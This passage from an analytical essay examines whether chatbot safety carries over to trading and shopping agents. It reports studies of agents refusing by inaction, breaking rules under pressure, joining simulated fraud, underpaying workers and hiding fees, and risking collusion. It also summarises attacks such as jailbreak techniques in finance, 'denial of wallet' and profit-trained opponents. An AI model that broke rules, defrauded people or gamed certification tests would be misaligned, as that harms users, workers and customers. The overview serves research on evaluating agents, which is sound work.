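That is an extreme case, and it probably rests on few examples, since the benchmark averages about 16 cases for each combination of setting, rule and source of pressure. Over the whole benchmark, six of the eight models broke rules more often when the user asked them to than when they had only a target to meet. The models that resisted users also tended to resist other people. GPT-5.4 broke rules in 11.3% of its actions under pressure from the user and 9.4% under pressure from others, while the rates for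 Qwen2.5-7B were 43.1% and 48.1%. Across the eight models, the correlation between these two rates is about 0.92.

This is some of the best evidence that robustness against a user carries over to other attackers. But it comes entirely from agents in economic settings and concerns rules that the agent could recognise. A seller who lies about a competing offer isn't asking Maria's assistant to break any rule.

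The seller's agent may also run on a model with a good record in chat, but Maria can't count on that model's safety training to protect her. In a simulation of financial fraud on social media, *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested rarely refused to take part, and that more capable models generally defrauded people more successfully.

### Refusing can be expensive

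A chatbot can pass a safety test by refusing a harmful request, and no one is worse off if it does nothing else. Much of the safety that Cartagena and Teixeira measured came from similar inaction. Without extra safety instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool calls in 74% of runs. For each of the six models, only 11% to 24% of the runs with at least one tool call were free of forbidden calls. Doing nothing may well have been the right response to those requests, but it isn't much use to someone who needs an agent to trade.

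Gupta and colleagues found a possible reason in the models' activations. A pattern associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 34% of unsafe calls in four models, and 90% in Gemma. But most of the improvement came from models making no call at all. When they still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80% of the time, so the pattern seems to affect whether an agent acts much more than how safely it acts.

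An economic agent can lose money by failing to act. A shop that refuses every offer will be left with its stock, and a trader that won't sell may still hold an asset when its price falls. The trading agents that looked robust because they hardly responded to the market had the same problem.

A dishonest counterparty can also impose costs without getting a deal. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues tested 14 kinds of attack on research agents, including "denial of wallet", in which the attacker makes the agent run up large bills for computing or other services. This attack had the highest average success rate, at 62%, while attacks that relied mainly on prompt wording stayed below 20%. The agents weren't trading, and they all used one open model, so the rate may not apply to a shopping assistant. But an assistant that rejects every bad offer would still incur a charge for each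 reply.

### Repeated deals and shared mistakes

Simple chat tests start afresh with each request, whereas a trading agent may remember past deals and face rising targets. Ling and colleagues ran agents for 30 periods with a continuous memory. In one version the performance target rose, and in a matched version it stayed fixed. Some agents followed the rules at first but began to break them as the target rose. A company that tested such an agent only before deployment would have missed this.

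The counterparty can also learn, as the profit-trained opponent did, and what it learns may work against every agent that uses the same model. Multi-turn jailbreak tests cover some of this, since their attackers adapt within a conversation. But they generally don't let an attacker develop a strategy over many deals and then use it on thousands of other people's agents.

Weaknesses shared by many AI buyers can also affect market prices. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain when buyers' mistakes would leave prices undistorted. Each buyer must be too small to affect the price much, and the mistakes must be independent and average out to zero. Suppose 1,000 shopping assistants each misjudge the value of a washing machine by £10, too high or too low at random. Their average error is typically about 30p. But if a seller's trick makes them all overestimate by £10, the average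 error is £10, and the market price may rise even for people who shop without an agent.

A chat failure can also spread, for example when someone publishes a working jailbreak, but financial failures can spread in more ways. Mao and colleagues describe 12 ways in which a failure in one part of a payment system can cause harm in another, such as a planted instruction that leads to an unauthorised transfer. They consider some of these more speculative because fewer studies support them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which examined 15 trading systems, adds that trading agents act at market speed and can change the prices they later rely on. Agents in law, healthcare and education don't normally face that kind of feedback.

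### The case for transfer

*FinVault* provides some of the strongest evidence that robustness does carry over, although Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude nearly the opposite. They tested ten models in 31 simulated financial jobs, such as assessing loans and processing payments. They identified 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations and attacked each with eight techniques. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the state of the business in a forbidden way, for example by getting a fraudulent application approved.

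The ASR ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% for Qwen3-Max. Yang and colleagues take these rates as a sign that current safety designs transfer poorly to finance. But they didn't test the same models in chat, so they can't tell whether the models were less robust in finance. Anthropic's two models had the lowest rates, at 6.7% and 7.4%, and the next best model had 16.5%. Anthropic's models were also among the most robust in the jailbreak studies, as one would expect if robustness transfers.

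Most of the techniques in *FinVault* came from attacks on chatbots, such as role play and hypothetical scenarios, so the results are good evidence that a model which resists these techniques in chat will also resist many of them in a bank. They are weaker evidence of how a model would handle a counterparty who uses false prices or invented rivals. An attacker who could try all eight techniques would do much better than the averages suggest, since at least one technique worked on 21% of the weaknesses for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26% for Haiku 4.5.

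Newer models have also done well against crude tricks in simulated trade. GPT-5 rarely sold coffee beans at a loss, even to buyers with absurd stories, and invented awards had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5. Models may have become better at recognising deception in general, which could explain the good results in both chat and trade, though nobody has isolated that cause.

Limited evidence suggests that training can transfer directly from chat to agents. *Before Retrieval Begins* describes a pilot in which researchers fine-tuned small models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. In three cases this reduced harmful tool calls without damaging the legitimate behaviour tested. Another model, Llama 3.2 3B, made fewer harmful calls but also fewer legitimate ones. Each result comes from a single training run. *ClawSafety* (2026)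 cites a finding by Plaut that the effects of safety training can persist after later training for helpfulness, though the balance between safety and helpfulness differs between chat and agents.

Some methods transfer from chat to economic settings more reliably than scores do. Static tests have greatly overstated how well defences work against jailbreaks, planted instructions and hard bargaining, so a company needs adaptive tests in every setting. A filter that detects planted instructions can also be useful wherever they appear, including in a seller's message, but it won't catch a seller's lies about the price.

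GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all of Cisco's single-message attacks, but lost money on average to the profit-trained opponent. This comparison exaggerates the difference between chat and trade, because Cisco's attacks were static and the trained opponent had searched for weaknesses. However, a company that used a static chat score to choose a bargaining agent would be making a mistake, because that score doesn't measure how well the agent resists an opponent that searches for its weaknesses.

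### What a loss rate of 0.5% could cost

Suppose an agent accepts a losing deal in 0.5% of its negotiations with manipulative counterparties, the rate for GPT-5 in the coffee-bean market. If the deals are independent, the chance of at least one loss in 200 such deals is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%

Now suppose the attacker gains $40 from each success. The expected gain per attempt is:

0.005 × $40 = $0.20

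The attacker profits on average as long as an attempt costs less than 20 cents. Automating the negotiation lets the attacker repeat it with little extra effort, so a success rate that looks negligible in a chat benchmark could be high enough to make repeated attacks profitable.

The dollar figures are invented for illustration, and the independence of the deals is also an assumption. If the losses are linked, the average is still one loss in 200 deals. But in the most extreme case, where a trick works either every time or never, there is a 0.5% chance of a loss on all 200 deals and otherwise no loss.

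An attacker who learns which tricks work can also profit when attempts cost more than the 20-cent limit, which the simple calculation would rule out. Suppose one trick in 100 works half the time and the others never work, which again gives an average success rate of 0.5%. An attacker who tries a new trick each time will need about 200 attempts to find a good one. At $1 per attempt, the search costs $200 and brings in $40. Each further attempt with that trick also costs $1 but brings in $20 on average, so the attacker recovers the remaining $160 after about nine more attempts.

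A loss rate of 0.5% may be acceptable to the user. If each loss costs the user $40 too, manipulation costs an average of 20 cents per deal with a dishonest counterparty. An agent that otherwise earns $5 per deal would still be well worth using. The same rate could be unacceptable for a chatbot's safeguard against helping with weapons, where failures can't be averaged in this way because a single one could be disastrous.

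### Scoring agents by what they lose

Instead of relying on chat scores, testers can measure an agent's realised loss against an opponent optimised to exploit it, as in the profit-driven search by Wang and colleagues. This test detects a bad deal even if the conversation looks normal. If testers also count the gains an agent misses by walking away, the agent can't score well by refusing every deal.

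However, testers need to know what each deal is worth, which is much harder to determine outside a simple game. They also need an honest opponent as a baseline if they want to measure manipulation.

The result also depends on the opponent. A small loss may mean the agent is robust or the search for attacks was too weak, and a later attacker with a better model may do more damage. A large loss doesn't directly predict what users will lose, because most counterparties won't have spent days optimising against their agent. To estimate users' losses, a company would also need to know how often its agent meets opponents that have.

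A score based only on money can reward harmful behaviour. In tests by Ling and colleagues, some agents had an incentive to pay less than the minimum wage or hide a fee. An agent that did so might profit at the expense of its workers or customers. Profit tests therefore need separate checks for broken rules and harm to third parties.

### Certification before an agent may trade

In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes requiring agents to pass robustness tests before they can enter a market. Agents with better results could take on riskier activities, ranging from small pre-approved tasks to independent contracts and the creation of further agents. Each level of access would have a spending limit.

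An agent's tier depends on three scores: how well it follows constraints when its instructions are shortened (CC), how well it resists invented facts (ER), and how it responds to pressure in ethical dilemmas (AS). For each score, a function g gives the highest tier whose threshold the agent meets. Then:

tier = min[g₁(CC), g₂(ER), g₃(AS)]

An agent that qualifies for tier 4 on two scores and tier 1 on the third gets tier 1, so it can't make up for a serious weakness with strengths elsewhere. Its scores also decay over time:

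effective score = certified score × e^(−λt)

Here t is the time since certification and λ is the rate of decay. With a decay rate of 1% a day, an agent certified at 0.9 would fall below a threshold of 0.8 after 12 days and need a new test. Baxi adds random audits, which are more frequent at higher tiers, and cancels the certificate if anyone changes the agent's model or architecture. An agent may delegate a task only to another agent certified for that task, and remains liable for the result.

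The weakest part of the proposal is the choice of tests. All three measure what models write in response to prompts or in conversation, and none measures losses in trade. The certificate therefore depends on the assumption that robustness in chat predicts robustness in markets, which is the claim that needs support. In the test on ethical dilemmas, a model can't score above zero unless it changes its position or becomes much less confident. Such changes may show openness to argument, but they could be a weakness in a negotiator.

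Baxi proves that certification limits an agent's exposure, defined as the total penalties on its active contracts. But the limit follows from the cap attached to each certification tier. It would hold even if a regulator assigned the tiers at random, and it doesn't cover an agent that pays too much.

A second claimed proof, that the market's overall safety never falls as it grows, seems mistaken. Baxi measures overall safety as average robustness, weighted by exposure. If the only agent in a market has a robustness of 0.9 and an exposure of $100, the average is 0.9. Adding an agent with a robustness of 0.6 and an exposure of $50 lowers it to 0.8, even if both agents are properly certified for their tiers.

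Baxi acknowledges several practical objections. The system covers only tasks whose results a program can check, its tests are expensive, and nobody has yet tried it in a simulated or real market. Developers might train agents to pass the tests without making them more robust. To counter this, Baxi proposes to keep changing the questions, use several different models as judges and make audits unpredictable. Whoever sets the thresholds would also have considerable power, and established firms might press for rules that keep competitors out.

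A certificate would have to cover the whole agent, not just its model. Puppala and colleagues ran the same model in eight agent designs, and the average rate of security failures ranged from 29% to 51%. Including the architecture in the certificate, as Baxi does, deals with this problem but adds to the cost, because every significant software update would require new tests.

Even a sound certificate for each agent might not cover harm that arises when agents interact. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, warn that groups of agents may collude or fail to coordinate in ways that tests of individual agents can't predict. They propose markets with their own safety rules, separated from the open internet and real financial systems. People would verify transactions before they take effect outside the market. The proposal is meant for large future networks of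 agents, not for today's shopping assistants. Such a barrier could stop a failure inside the market from reaching Maria's bank account, but someone would have to check each purchase, and the false price that deceived the agent could also deceive that person.
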